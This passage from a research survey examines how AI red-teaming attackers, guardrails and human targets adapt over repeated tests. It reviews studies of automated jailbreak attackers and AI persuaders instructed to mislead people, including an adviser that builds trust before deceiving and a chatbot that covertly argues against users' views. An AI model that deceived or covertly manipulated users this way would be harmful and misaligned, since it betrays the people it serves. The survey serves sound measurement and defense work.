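At iteration 12, the attacker facing a frozen defender had lost half its variety, while the co-trained attacker had lost about a tenth. By iteration 24, both had lost nearly half. Updating the defender apparently delayed the narrowing without preventing it. Both attackers probably narrowed because training rewarded only success, so they repeated whatever had worked. By the end, more than 80% of the training attacks in each arm began with the same four words.

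The last two rows show that testing attackers against different defenders can hide a difference between them. Near the end of training, the two attackers had similar success rates against their current defenders. When both faced the same untrained defender, the co-trained attacker succeeded 17 percentage points more often, even though the other attacker had trained against that defender.

However, each arm was run only once, and training involves many random choices. The two arms had identical settings for the first two iterations, before the first defender update, but their variety scores already differed by 0.16. Three earlier co-trained runs scored 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, so the co-trained arm's 0.891 was unusually high. The frozen arm's 0.496 is still well below all four co-trained scores, but the typical gap may be closer to 0.27 than to 0.40.

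*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports those three runs, which give firmer evidence that co-trained attackers improve. The attacker's first-attempt success rate against the untrained defender rose from 4%, 0% and 0% to 73%, 58% and 81%. By the end of each run, though, at least one of the attacker's eight attempts succeeded for every request, so the success rate over eight attempts could not rise further.

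A narrow attacker may also fail against a defender that has learned its usual method, and this weakness will not show in its score against the untrained defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore also tested their attackers on models not used in training. Training does not always narrow attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which trained one model as both attacker and defender, reports attacks 4% more varied than the untrained model's. It used a different training method and measure of variety, so the two findings may not conflict.

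### Testing saved versions against each other

Developers who save versions of the attacker and the defender during training can run a full crossed design, which tests every saved attacker against every saved defender. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) did this for guardrails, which are filters that approve or block each action an AI agent tries to take. Both sides learned by revising written notes on what had worked, while their weights stayed the same, so each saved version was just a set of notes.

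Man and colleagues scored every saved attacker against every saved guardrail, allowing five attempts per harmful goal, and used the results to choose opponents for further training. Training only against the latest attacker could reopen weaknesses that earlier training had fixed, so they chose the mix of old and new attackers that was hardest for the guardrails to resist. This method works even when the results are circular, meaning that no single attacker is strongest against every guardrail.

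They then tested the finished guardrail on scenarios kept out of training, with a different AI model as the attacker. Attack success averaged 14.1%, compared with 78.4% without a guardrail. That result covers only the final guardrail, so it doesn't show how much either side improved from one round to the next.

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) reports a smaller crossed test of attacks on AI search agents, in which the third round's attacker did better than the first round's against the defenders from all three rounds. The attacker improved against the defenders in the test (historical progress), but not necessarily against all possible defenders (global progress).

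An attacker's success rate can also rise while each success achieves less. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76% over three cycles of co-training, but the harmful answers became less convincing, with their average rating falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The defender also improved against five held-out attack methods, which served as benchmark attackers. The harm score of its answers to them fell from 0.272 to 0.115. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have thought that the attacker was gaining on the defender.

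### Scoring attack and defense separately

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, tried to separate the two sides within each attack. Their arena has an attacker, a target model that holds made-up secrets, and a defense that can block messages to the target or edit its replies. When the defense blocks an attack, the arena still sends it to the target and scores the reply, but doesn't deliver that reply to the attacker. The attacker's score, or potency, is the harm in the target's unfiltered reply. The defense's score is the harm it removed:

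harm removed = harm in the unfiltered reply − harm in the delivered reply

The potency score can distinguish a strong attacker from a weak one even when a defense blocks every attack and both have a success rate of zero. The arena also records whether the defense or the target stopped each attack. In one run of 30 attacks, a deliberately minimal defense had a perfect record even though it blocked nothing, because the target refused every time.

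Shen and colleagues also erased the attacker's strategy notes before each pairing so that the order of the pairings wouldn't matter. Within a pairing, the attacker could still learn across 30 attacks.

These measures still do not separate attacker strength from defender resistance, because potency depends on the target as well as the attacker. With the same weak defense, the attacker succeeded in none of 30 attempts against one target and in 21 of 30 against another. Potency scores are therefore comparable only when the target stays the same, as with scores against any frozen defender.

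The defense's score also depends on the attacker, because it measures how much harm the defense removes. A defense that blocks everything scores 0.8 if the target's unfiltered reply would have had a harm score of 0.8, but only 0.1 if it would have had a harm score of 0.1. If attackers get stronger, the defense's score will rise even though the defense hasn't changed. Dividing the harm removed by the harm in the unfiltered reply would give 100% in both cases, but this doesn't work when the target refuses without the defense's help, because the unfiltered harm is then zero.

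The separation is weaker still when the defense rewrites an attack instead of blocking it, because the target receives only the rewritten version and the arena has no score for the original. The arena also gives the attacker hints based on earlier results, so the attacker's later attacks may already be adapted to that defense. In that case, their potency depends partly on the pairing. Erasing the attacker's notes afterwards prevents this adaptation from carrying over to the next pairing, but doesn't remove it from the current one.

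The published experiment can't show how well the method works, because it reports success rates for the pairings instead of the two separate scores. Most of these rates come from a single run. When Shen and colleagues repeated one pairing three times, the rates were 20%, 0% and 20%. They tested one of the four targets with the attacker in a different state, so the results for that target aren't fully comparable with the others.

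### Measuring a defense as it hardens

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler arrangement. In each round, an AI attacker looks for ways past a guardrail, and an AI defender then adds rules to stop the attacks that worked. Only those rules carry over to the next round. Both agents start each round afresh, and their weights never change.

Huang and colleagues found that, over four rounds, the share of harmful requests for which the attacker failed rose from 0% to 45%. When the attacker succeeded, the average number of attempts it needed reached 11.09, up from 1.50 at the start. Because the attacker starts afresh each time, it serves as a benchmark, so both increases can reasonably count as hardening of the guardrail.

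The average number of attempts understates the hardening because it leaves out requests where the attacker never succeeded. The attacker could make up to 30 attempts per request, and counting each of those requests as 30 attempts would raise the final average from about 11 to about 20.

A third measure, cross-round defense efficacy, tests whether the guardrail still stops older attacks:

CRDE(i, j) = the share of successful attacks from round j that the guardrail from round i stops, where j is no later than i

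These tests fill half of a table that compares each version of the guardrail with the attacks from each round, much like a CIAO (current individual vs. ancestral opponents) plot. Later guardrails did better against the attacks from every round, so the new rules had not undone the earlier ones.

However, the measure is biased in the defense's favor, because it uses only attacks that have succeeded once. Some of these may fail on a second try even against the same guardrail, as a third of the replays did in Security Arena. Huang and colleagues could estimate this effect by replaying each round's attacks on the guardrail that those attacks originally beat.

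They ran a similar experiment on ten known flaws in a pharmacy management program, with a defending agent that rewrote the program's code. They counted a defense as successful only if the attack failed and the program still worked, which matters because an agent can stop an attack by breaking the program. In a comparison system without an attacker to guide the repairs, up to 60% of cases ended with the attack failing but the service broken. With the attacker's reports, no cases ended that way, and the defending agent fixed nine of the ten flaws by the fifth round.

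Huang and colleagues concluded that the attacker had improved too, because the number of different successful attacks rose from five to seven. But that number is a running total, so it can't fall, and an attacker with fixed weights and no memory can increase it just by having more rounds.

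## Experiments on people who meet the same AI persuader repeatedly

Unlike an AI defender, a person remembers earlier attacks whether or not the tester allows it. In a few experiments, the same person has faced the same persuader several times in one sitting, which shows how a human defender changes between attempts. The persuader is the attacker, each question is a round, and the success rate is how often the person's final answer is the one the persuader argued for.

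### A quiz with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 worked as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, and the others discussed each question in a live chat with either a human persuader or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker gave the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

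Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Someone who ignored the persuader would have given that answer about half the time, because each question had two answers and the persuader's was assigned at random. Claude therefore added about 17.5 percentage points and the humans about 10. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers, which it persuaded people to choose in 45.7% of attempts, compared with 35.4% for humans. For right answers, the rates were 88.6% and 85.1%.

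These are averages over the whole quiz, and Claude's success rate fell as the quiz went on. Claude led human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question, but its success rate then fell by about one point per question, while the human persuaders showed no decline. The table shows how a steady decline of one point per question would affect Claude's lead in quizzes of different lengths. The last row assumes that the decline continued after the tenth question.

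| Questions in the quiz | Lead on the last question | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 points | 13 points |
| 5 | 9 points | 11 points |
| 10 | 4 points | 8.5 points |
| 15 | −1 point | 6 points |

The average lead of 8.5 points over ten questions is close to the 7.6 that Liu and colleagues observed. With only one question, they would have reported a lead of about 13 points for the same AI model. With fifteen, they might still have reported 6 points, even though Claude would have been no more persuasive than a human by the end.

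Something similar happened in a follow-up experiment with another AI model, DeepSeek v3. Its lead started at about 7 points, but its success rate fell by about 0.8 points per question, so the lead was gone by the tenth question. Its average lead over the whole quiz was still about 3 points. This comparison is less reliable because the human results came from the first experiment, which used partly different questions.

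The decline was mostly in Claude's deceptive attempts. Its success rate fell by 1.58 percentage points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 0.45 points when it argued for the right one, a drop that could be chance. If the decline was steady, Claude's deceptive attempts succeeded about 53% of the time on the first question and 39% on the tenth, not far above the human persuaders' 35%.

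Liu and colleagues did not plan the order analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. But DeepSeek showed the same pattern with different quiz takers, which makes a chance result unlikely. Both AI models date from late 2024, and a newer model might lose its advantage faster, more slowly or not at all.

### Possible reasons for the decline

Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers learned to discount the AI after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. They looked at people who were still at least 80% confident in the right answer after the persuader had argued for the wrong one. After this happened, quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the figures were 59.1% and 60.0%. If the drop for Claude occurred only because people who catch a wrong argument know more or are more skeptical to begin with, a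 similar drop should have appeared with human persuaders.

Claude's repetitive phrasing may also have contributed, since people may resist a tactic once they notice it. An AI model that Liu and colleagues used to analyze the chats counted 5.3 repetitive habits of phrasing per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for humans. Believing that the partner was an AI seems to matter less. About nine in ten quiz takers recognized Claude as an AI, but about half of those with a human partner also thought they were talking to an AI, and they complied about as often as the rest of that group. That comparison involved few people, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

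Quiz takers may have learned something about the human persuaders even though the persuaders' success rate held steady. Each human persuader worked with one quiz taker throughout and may have improved with practice, which would have offset any growing wariness. Claude may have changed too, because it could see the whole chat from earlier questions. Each result therefore depends on both the persuader and the quiz taker at that point in the quiz, and quiz takers' reasons to become warier only partly explain the decline in Claude's success rate.

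### Advisers who are always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled what people could learn about the persuader. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again. Participants didn't know the adviser had instructions to argue for a particular answer.

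To give the adviser a track record, Jones and colleagues had it argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

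In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was one the participant had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer, whatever its record. All three experiments used GPT-4.5. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

| Participant and feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
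|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, saw correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, did not see them | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, saw correct answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct, did not see them | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect on whether participants followed its advice. Unsure participants followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had always been right. Confident participants followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often, 48% versus 38%, though that difference could be chance.

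With feedback, participants became much warier of the bad adviser, but not wary enough. Of the unsure participants who had just seen the adviser fail four times, 61% still took its advice. They would have switched about 40% of the time by chance, because they had so little confidence in their own answers.

Feedback also made people more vulnerable to an adviser with a good record. The always-right adviser talked 67% of confident participants out of a correct answer when feedback had confirmed its record, compared with 38% without feedback. An attacker could exploit this by giving honest advice until the moment it matters. Because the two effects nearly cancel out, a tester who averaged the good and bad advisers would get a success rate of 44% with feedback and 43% without, and might conclude that feedback has no effect.

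The third experiment included a simpler adviser that only displayed a message naming one answer as correct. With feedback, 25% of participants followed this message if it had always been right and 6% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%. Conversation made the advice more persuasive, but people could learn from the adviser's record without conversation.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants saw the correct answers. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the quiz, where people became warier of AI persuaders but not of human ones. The human advisers may have gained little from being right because they often explained correct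 answers badly, as when one said that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity".

### Changes in the questions and the attacker

Jones and colleagues' first experiment shows how easily success rates over a series of rounds can mislead. Among participants with feedback, the always-wrong adviser's success rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, then jumped to 61% in the fifth, counting only conversations in which it disagreed with the participant. The rate jumped because participants had felt sure about the first four questions but not the fifth, not because they had forgotten the adviser's failures. A phishing tester who follows three obvious lures with a subtle one may see a similar jump.

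The attacker also changed within a session. Across the four experiments, the AI advisers gave up their assigned position in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth conversations. Part of this rise came from the third experiment, where the last question was especially hard to argue. Jones and colleagues report that language models can also follow their instructions less reliably as a chat gets longer. Some of Claude's decline in the quiz could have the same cause, and restarting Claude with an empty memory halfway through would show how much. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations, so this weakness may matter less with newer models.

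People may follow an attacker they consider unreliable, so asking their opinion of it is not a good substitute for testing their behavior. Participants who had seen the always-wrong adviser fail rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed it. In the second experiment, participants without feedback noticed that the always-wrong adviser made more mistakes than the always-right one, but followed both equally often. A survey after a security exercise could therefore show that staff have become more suspicious even though their behavior hasn't changed.

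Participants also had trouble telling deception from error. Those who had seen the always-wrong adviser fail thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them were almost equally likely explanations. People who mistake an attack for incompetence may stop trusting that adviser without becoming more careful with the next one.

### Feedback as part of the measurement

In these experiments, people adapted to the adviser's record only when they were told the outcome. Feedback after each round is therefore as much a part of the test as the wording of the lure. Staff who click learn the outcome if the firm sends them to a training page, but not if it silently records the click. With the same attacker and the same staff, the two policies could produce different success rates in the next round.

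Even when nobody tells quiz takers whether the persuader was lying, they can work it out if a bonus appears after each correct answer. A debriefing at the end of a study doesn't affect that study's results, but it may change how the same people behave in the next one. Jones and colleagues, for example, told participants afterwards that the adviser had been an AI instructed to argue for particular answers, and gave them all the correct answers, so those participants would no longer be a fresh sample for a similar experiment.

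Defenders probably learn faster in a test that gives immediate feedback than they would in real life. Victims of fraud may discover it weeks later, or never. Someone who takes bad financial or career advice may be unable to tell whether the advice caused the bad result, and many political and personal questions never get a clear answer. Defenders who adapt quickly in a well-run test may therefore barely adapt to the same attacker after its release.

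People can sometimes tell whether advice was right without being told. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people learned to judge advisers who gave numerical estimates without ever seeing the right answers. If an adviser dates the US Constitution to 1450, most people can tell that the date is wrong. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, more than 90% of the people working alone got 12 of the 54 questions right, so on those questions many quiz takers could tell from what they already knew that the persuader was lying. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found difficult, and people working alone got only about half of them right.

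People who spotted a false claim did not always conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants who received no feedback accepted 81% of true claims and 48% of false ones when the adviser disagreed with them. Yet they trusted the always-wrong adviser no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to decide that the adviser was unreliable.

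All of this learning was a response to what the adviser had already done. The experiments did not pay participants for accuracy, and each participant had only five short conversations in a single session. People might learn more with money at stake or after months of using the same assistant.

### Teaching resistance before the attack

Defenders can also adapt through training before they meet the attacker. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model. They predict the next word of a text, imitate example answers, and choose between responses as a reward system would. In the process, they learn how a model can produce biased or manipulative text. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

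Afterwards, each of the 274 participants met an AI persuader in one of three scenarios. The persuader asked for a charity donation, tried to get money without giving a specific cause, or promoted certain hotels on a booking site. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. In the control group, 32.4% of those asked for money without a cause agreed to pay. Reducing those odds by 42% would lower the share to about 22%, which is roughly a third fewer victims rather than 42% fewer.

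The evidence is thin, because the data are compatible with anything from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds. No real money changed hands. Each participant met a persuader only once, so the experiment doesn't show how long the resistance lasts. Unlike the video, the tutorial was interactive and included examples of manipulation, and either difference could have made people more careful. People who took the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group did, but those ratings didn't explain who resisted.

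The tutorial also reduced persuasion by the charity and the hotel site, so some of what people learned was a general reluctance to agree. A firm that judged such training only by phishing click rates would not notice if staff had also started ignoring genuine requests. But the effect may have been partly selective, because among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial offered more than the control group to the charity and less to the persuader without a cause.

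Fan and colleagues' control group also provides a check on tests that use an AI model in place of a human defender. OpenAI had used an AI as the target in the scenario where the persuader asks for money without a cause, and reported success rates of up to 57%, compared with 32.4% for people. The two tests differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason for caution. A simulated person would be useful as a defender because testers can keep it unchanged between tests. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that a naive persuader too easily swayed an ordinary language model playing a person. An AI judge rated a version that explicitly tracked its beliefs as behaving more like a person.

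### Do one-shot studies overstate persuasion?

Most persuasion studies measure people's views before and after a single message or conversation. Researchers disagree about whether the results overstate or understate what AI persuaders will achieve in practice.

One argument that they are too high is that people rarely have such conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

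Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to persuade. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of its users never had one in which basic income came up.

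But the lack of openings can't explain the whole difference. If the entire effect came from the 60% who had such a conversation, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot also argued much more weakly, because its instructions limited it to one passing mention of basic income per session. Because most people encountered little persuasion, the experiment doesn't show that they learned to resist it.

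The timing of the measurement also matters, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and such effects fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of an AI persuader fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 when researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. For human persuaders, it fell from 7.3 to 0.4. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found more durable effects, with 36% to 42% of the initial change remaining after a month. Some of the fading can begin during the conversation. When Moore and colleagues asked people for their view after every message, about half barely changed it, while the others changed it a lot early on and then partly reverted.

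One-shot results could also be too high because a person who meets a persuader only once has no chance to find out that it is unreliable. In the quiz, Claude's advantage was greatest on the first question, and a one-shot study would have measured only that question.

One-shot studies, however, leave out familiarity. People use the same assistant for months, it may know a lot about them, and it can return to a subject many times. Users' average trust in Velez and colleagues' chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale in the four weeks before it began covertly trying to persuade them. In Jones and colleagues' study, confident participants were much easier to mislead after they had seen the adviser proved right four times. Many one-shot studies also use a fixed text rather than a conversation, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations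 were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

Trust may not have much room to grow, though, because people trust AI advisers from the start. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant. After four correct answers it won 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. This comparison understates the benefit of a good record, because GPT-5 was arguing for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last. When Jones and colleagues corrected for this in an unplanned analysis, the win rate rose from 74% to 90%.

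The evidence so far suggests that one-shot studies overstate how much a chatbot can change political opinions, because chances to bring up politics are rare and the effects fade. This may not be true of fraud, because a scammer can start the conversation and needs to convince the victim only until the payment goes through. The main uncertainty about fraud is how much previous victims and targets have learned, which a one-shot study cannot measure.

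Few studies follow people long enough to measure how an AI persuader's effect changes with repeated contact. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single fixed message. The meta-analysis includes Liu and colleagues' quiz only as one average, which hides the decline from question to question. Hölbling and colleagues note that most research on AI persuasion uses one-off scenarios, and call for studies that track whether the effects grow or shrink over repeated contact.

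*Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive conversations between AI models and 770 Italian adults over four waves, with measures of persuasion after each session. Such data can show whether people become harder to persuade, but attributing any change to the earlier conversations would require comparing these participants with people who first meet the AI in the last wave.

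## Methods for retesting people who remember the last test

Psychologists, survey researchers and exam boards have long had to test people who remember earlier tests. They cannot reset a person the way a developer can reset an AI model, so they compare people who have taken the test different numbers of times.

### The Solomon four-group design

In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design for experiments in which an opening test might change how people respond to what follows. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley give the example of a film against antisemitism. Some viewers might enjoy it as a love story and miss the message, but they would probably notice it if they had just answered 100 questions about their attitudes to Jews.

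The researcher divides people at random into four groups. Two groups take the opening test and two don't. One group from each pair then gets the treatment, and all four take the final test.

Suppose a firm with 10,000 employees wants to know how a spring training course affects phishing clicks. It puts 2,000 people in each group. The January emails come from the best AI attacker available at the time, and the October emails from a newer one.

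| Group | Clicks in January | Course in spring | Clicks in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Yes | 7% |
| 2 | 10% | No | 9% |
| 3 | Not tested | Yes | 7% |
| 4 | Not tested | No | 12% |

Groups 2 and 4 differ only in the January test, so the test reduced October clicks by 3 percentage points. The course reduced clicks by 5 points among people who had skipped the test (groups 3 and 4), but by only 2 points among those who had taken it (groups 1 and 2). The test and the course may have taught the same lesson. If the firm had tested everyone in January, it would have underestimated the course's effect at a firm that had never tested its staff. The difference between 5 and 2 points has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a much smaller firm could easily have missed it.

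Group 4 had neither the January test nor the course, so Campbell and Stanley would also compare its October result with the January results of groups 1 and 2. That comparison normally measures the effect of outside events and changes in people over time. Here the rate rose from 10% to 12%, but the attacker also changed, so the firm can't tell how much of the rise came from changes in the staff.

A fifth group solves this. The firm leaves its remaining 2,000 employees untested and untrained until October, then sends them emails from January's attacker. Suppose 8% click. Outside events must then have reduced clicks by 2 points, from 10% to 8%, and the new attacker must have added 4 points, from 8% to 12%. A firm that tested everyone in both months and ran no course would see only group 2's results:

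10% − 2 (outside events) + 4 (new attacker) − 3 (January test) = 9%

Its click rate would fall by a point even though the attacker had improved a lot. The 4 points are the attacker's gain against untested staff, and the gain against tested staff could differ.

This method, like any that uses a randomly chosen untested group, relies on the weak assumption that tested people don't pass on what they learned. The firm can limit this problem by assigning whole offices instead of individuals, but Campbell and Stanley point out that it must then analyze office averages. Twenty offices provide 20 observations, however many people work in them. The firm should also count everyone it assigned to the course, including those who never attended. Leaving them out would make the course look better than it is, because people who attend are probably more conscientious.

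Most of the studies that Campbell and Stanley cited in 1963 did not find that opening tests made people more responsive to a treatment. A few found the opposite, including Solomon's own, in which an opening test made spelling lessons less effective. Campbell and Stanley thought the full design might not be worth "the more than double effort" and that researchers could often skip the opening test. Their advice is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether a course works, but a tester who has years of results from the same staff needs to know how the earlier tests affected them.

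### Panel conditioning in the US unemployment rate

Survey researchers often question the same group of people, called a panel, several times. Panel conditioning is a change in people's answers caused by taking part. *Health in Germany*, which describes a new national health panel, treats it as a learning effect. Panel conditioning can make answers better or worse. According to *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, a survey of Austrian voters, people may become familiar with the question format but may also take less care.

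Researchers can detect conditioning with a rotating panel, in which some people join and others leave every round, so newcomers and veterans answer the same questions at the same time. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, uses this design and contacts about 60,000 households a month. Each household takes part for four months, has eight months off and then returns for four more. In any month, about an eighth of the households are due for their first interview, an eighth for their second, and so on up to the eighth.

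Each of these eight groups should represent the whole country, so their unemployment rates should differ only by chance. But *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2014) found that the rate in the first half of 2014 was 7.5% among households in their first interview and 6.1% among those in their eighth. The official rate was 6.5%. *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment* (Ahn and Hamilton, 2019, revised 2021) found a similar gap from July 2001 to December 2020, when the rate averaged 6.7% in the first interview and 5.8% in the eighth. The share of people working or looking for work also fell between those interviews, from 65.7% to 64.0%.

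This bias has grown, so it distorts comparisons over time more than a constant bias would. Krueger and colleagues report average rates of 7.3% in the first interview and 6.8% in the eighth for 1976–1980, and 9.3% and 8.3% for 2009–2013. The gap grew from about 7% to 12% of the eighth-interview rate.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the bias. Krueger and colleagues emphasize households that don't respond. Nonresponse rose when the government redesigned the survey in 1994, and they estimate that this rise accounts for up to 45% of the jump in the bias at that time. Among households that completed all eight interviews, the bias increased only slightly. They also found no such bias in Canada's labor survey and only a modest one in Britain's, so repeated interviews don't always have this effect.

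Ahn and Hamilton think the main reason is that some unemployed people are embarrassed by their situation and lose interest in the interviews. Or people may gradually learn what the questions mean, which would fit the larger bias among less educated people. From 2001 to 2008, measured unemployment fell by 0.21 points per interview among people without a high school diploma, compared with 0.05 points among college graduates. But the first group's unemployment rate was also about four times as high. When unemployment rose after 2008, the bias grew among college graduates too, and it is hard to see why the recession would have made them worse at understanding the questions.

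To correct the bias, Ahn and Hamilton estimate how each group would have answered in a first interview. A crude version would multiply an eighth-interview rate by 6.7/5.8, which turns 5.0% into about 5.8%. This assumes that the bias changes slowly and that first answers are the most accurate. Krueger and colleagues are less sure about the second assumption. The earlier interviews tracked some other measures of economic slack a little better, but giving those interviews more weight did not noticeably improve estimates of how unemployment relates to inflation, wages or growth.

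A firm could run its phishing tests as a rotating panel and compare newcomers with veterans in the same quarter. This would show the effect of earlier tests, because both groups face the same attacker on the same date. Click rates of 12% for newcomers and 9% for veterans could both be correct, because a phishing test can change the behavior it measures. In an unemployment survey, different rates from the first and eighth interviews can't both be right, because an interview doesn't give anyone a job.

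Some panels have no newcomers to compare with. The Austrian researchers instead compared people who had completed different numbers of rounds, up to 23, on measures such as failed attention checks. A firm could compare staff who have received different numbers of test emails. However, people who stay for 23 rounds may have been more careful from the start.

### Refreshment samples

Veterans can also differ from newcomers because some of the original panel has dropped out. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) explains how refreshment samples help. These are new random samples of people who answer the same questions at the same time as a later round of the panel.

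One of Deng and colleagues' examples is a poll about the 2008 US presidential election. In October 2008, 65.0% of the remaining panel had given the candidates a lot of thought, compared with 72.2% of the newcomers. Interviews about politics might be expected to make people more interested, not less. Deng and colleagues concluded that the most interested members had been more likely to drop out. This may be because the pollsters had offered extra money to slow responders, who tended to be less interested.

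The same approach can estimate how the missing people would have behaved. Suppose a tester sends phishing emails to 1,000 volunteers from the public, and 800 are still taking part a year later. Of those 800, 8% click, compared with 10% of a fresh sample. If the full panel would also have clicked at 10%, the 200 who left would have had a click rate of

(10% − 0.8 × 8%) / 0.2 = 18%

This assumes that the earlier tests had no effect on the 800 who stayed. If the tests made them more careful, the people who left may have been no more careless than anyone else. The refreshment sample reveals the 2-point gap but not how much of it comes from learning and how much from dropout.

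Deng and colleagues use the panel members' earlier answers to learn more about who leaves. Even with those answers, a yes-or-no question asked in two rounds gives seven equations for eight unknown probabilities. They get the eighth equation by assuming that a person's first and second answers can both affect dropout, but that the effect of one doesn't depend on the other. The panel data can't confirm this assumption.

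The newcomers must also represent the population. People bored by politics might agree to a survey a year before an election but refuse one a month before it. Likewise, people who have become suspicious of strangers online may refuse to join a study of online fraud, which would make the newcomers more gullible than the public.

### Common questions and test equating

Exam boards give new questions to new students each year. Test equating puts the results of different exams on the same scale, often by repeating some questions from an earlier exam. If this year's students do better on the repeated questions than earlier students did, they are probably stronger, and the board can take that into account when it judges how hard the new questions are.

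Item response theory, a family of statistical models, makes this calculation possible. If each phishing email plays the part of an exam question, one common version adds a multiplier to the *a* − *d* model:

logit *p* = *s*(*a* − *d*)

Here *a* is the strength of a single email and *d* is its recipient's resistance. The new term, *s*, describes how sharply the email separates careful people from careless ones. An email with a low *s* is a poor common question because its click rate changes little even when people's resistance changes a lot.

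Suppose *s* is 1 for every email. In January, 10% of staff click on a set of emails that the firm will use again. In October, 6% click on the repeated emails and 10% click on new emails from a new attacker. The odds of a click on the repeated emails have fallen by a factor of about 1.7, so the firm concludes that its staff have become more resistant. It can then estimate that the new emails would have fooled about 16% of the staff in January.

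The estimate is wrong if staff already know the repeated emails, perhaps because they remember them or because someone posted a screenshot in the office chat. The drop from 10% to 6% would then show only that people recognize those particular emails. If their general resistance is unchanged, the new emails would have fooled 10% in January, and the attacker has not improved.

Common questions can also become outdated. An email about a video service that the firm has stopped using will get fewer clicks even if nobody has become more careful. The tester will mistake this drop for greater caution and again overestimate the new attacker. If the firm instead starts using a service that an old email imitates, the tester will underestimate the new attacker.

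A tester can look for repeated emails whose click rates have changed much more than the others' and drop them. This doesn't help if all the repeated emails have leaked or aged together. Leaks are harder to prevent than in exams, where boards can keep questions secret and collect the papers afterwards, because a phishing email stays in the inbox of everyone who receives it and a good security team wants staff to warn each other.

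### Rating how hard an email is to detect

Another approach, which needs no repeated emails, is to rate each email's difficulty from its content, for example with NIST's Phish Scale. Dawkins and Jacobs list 23 kinds of telltale cue in their guide to the scale, which counts up to 8 cues in an email as "few" and 15 or more as "many". The rater also scores how well the story fits the recipients, using five parts that each range from 0 to 8. The rater adds the first four, which include relevance to the recipients' work and to current events, and subtracts the fifth, which covers earlier training, warnings or other exposure.

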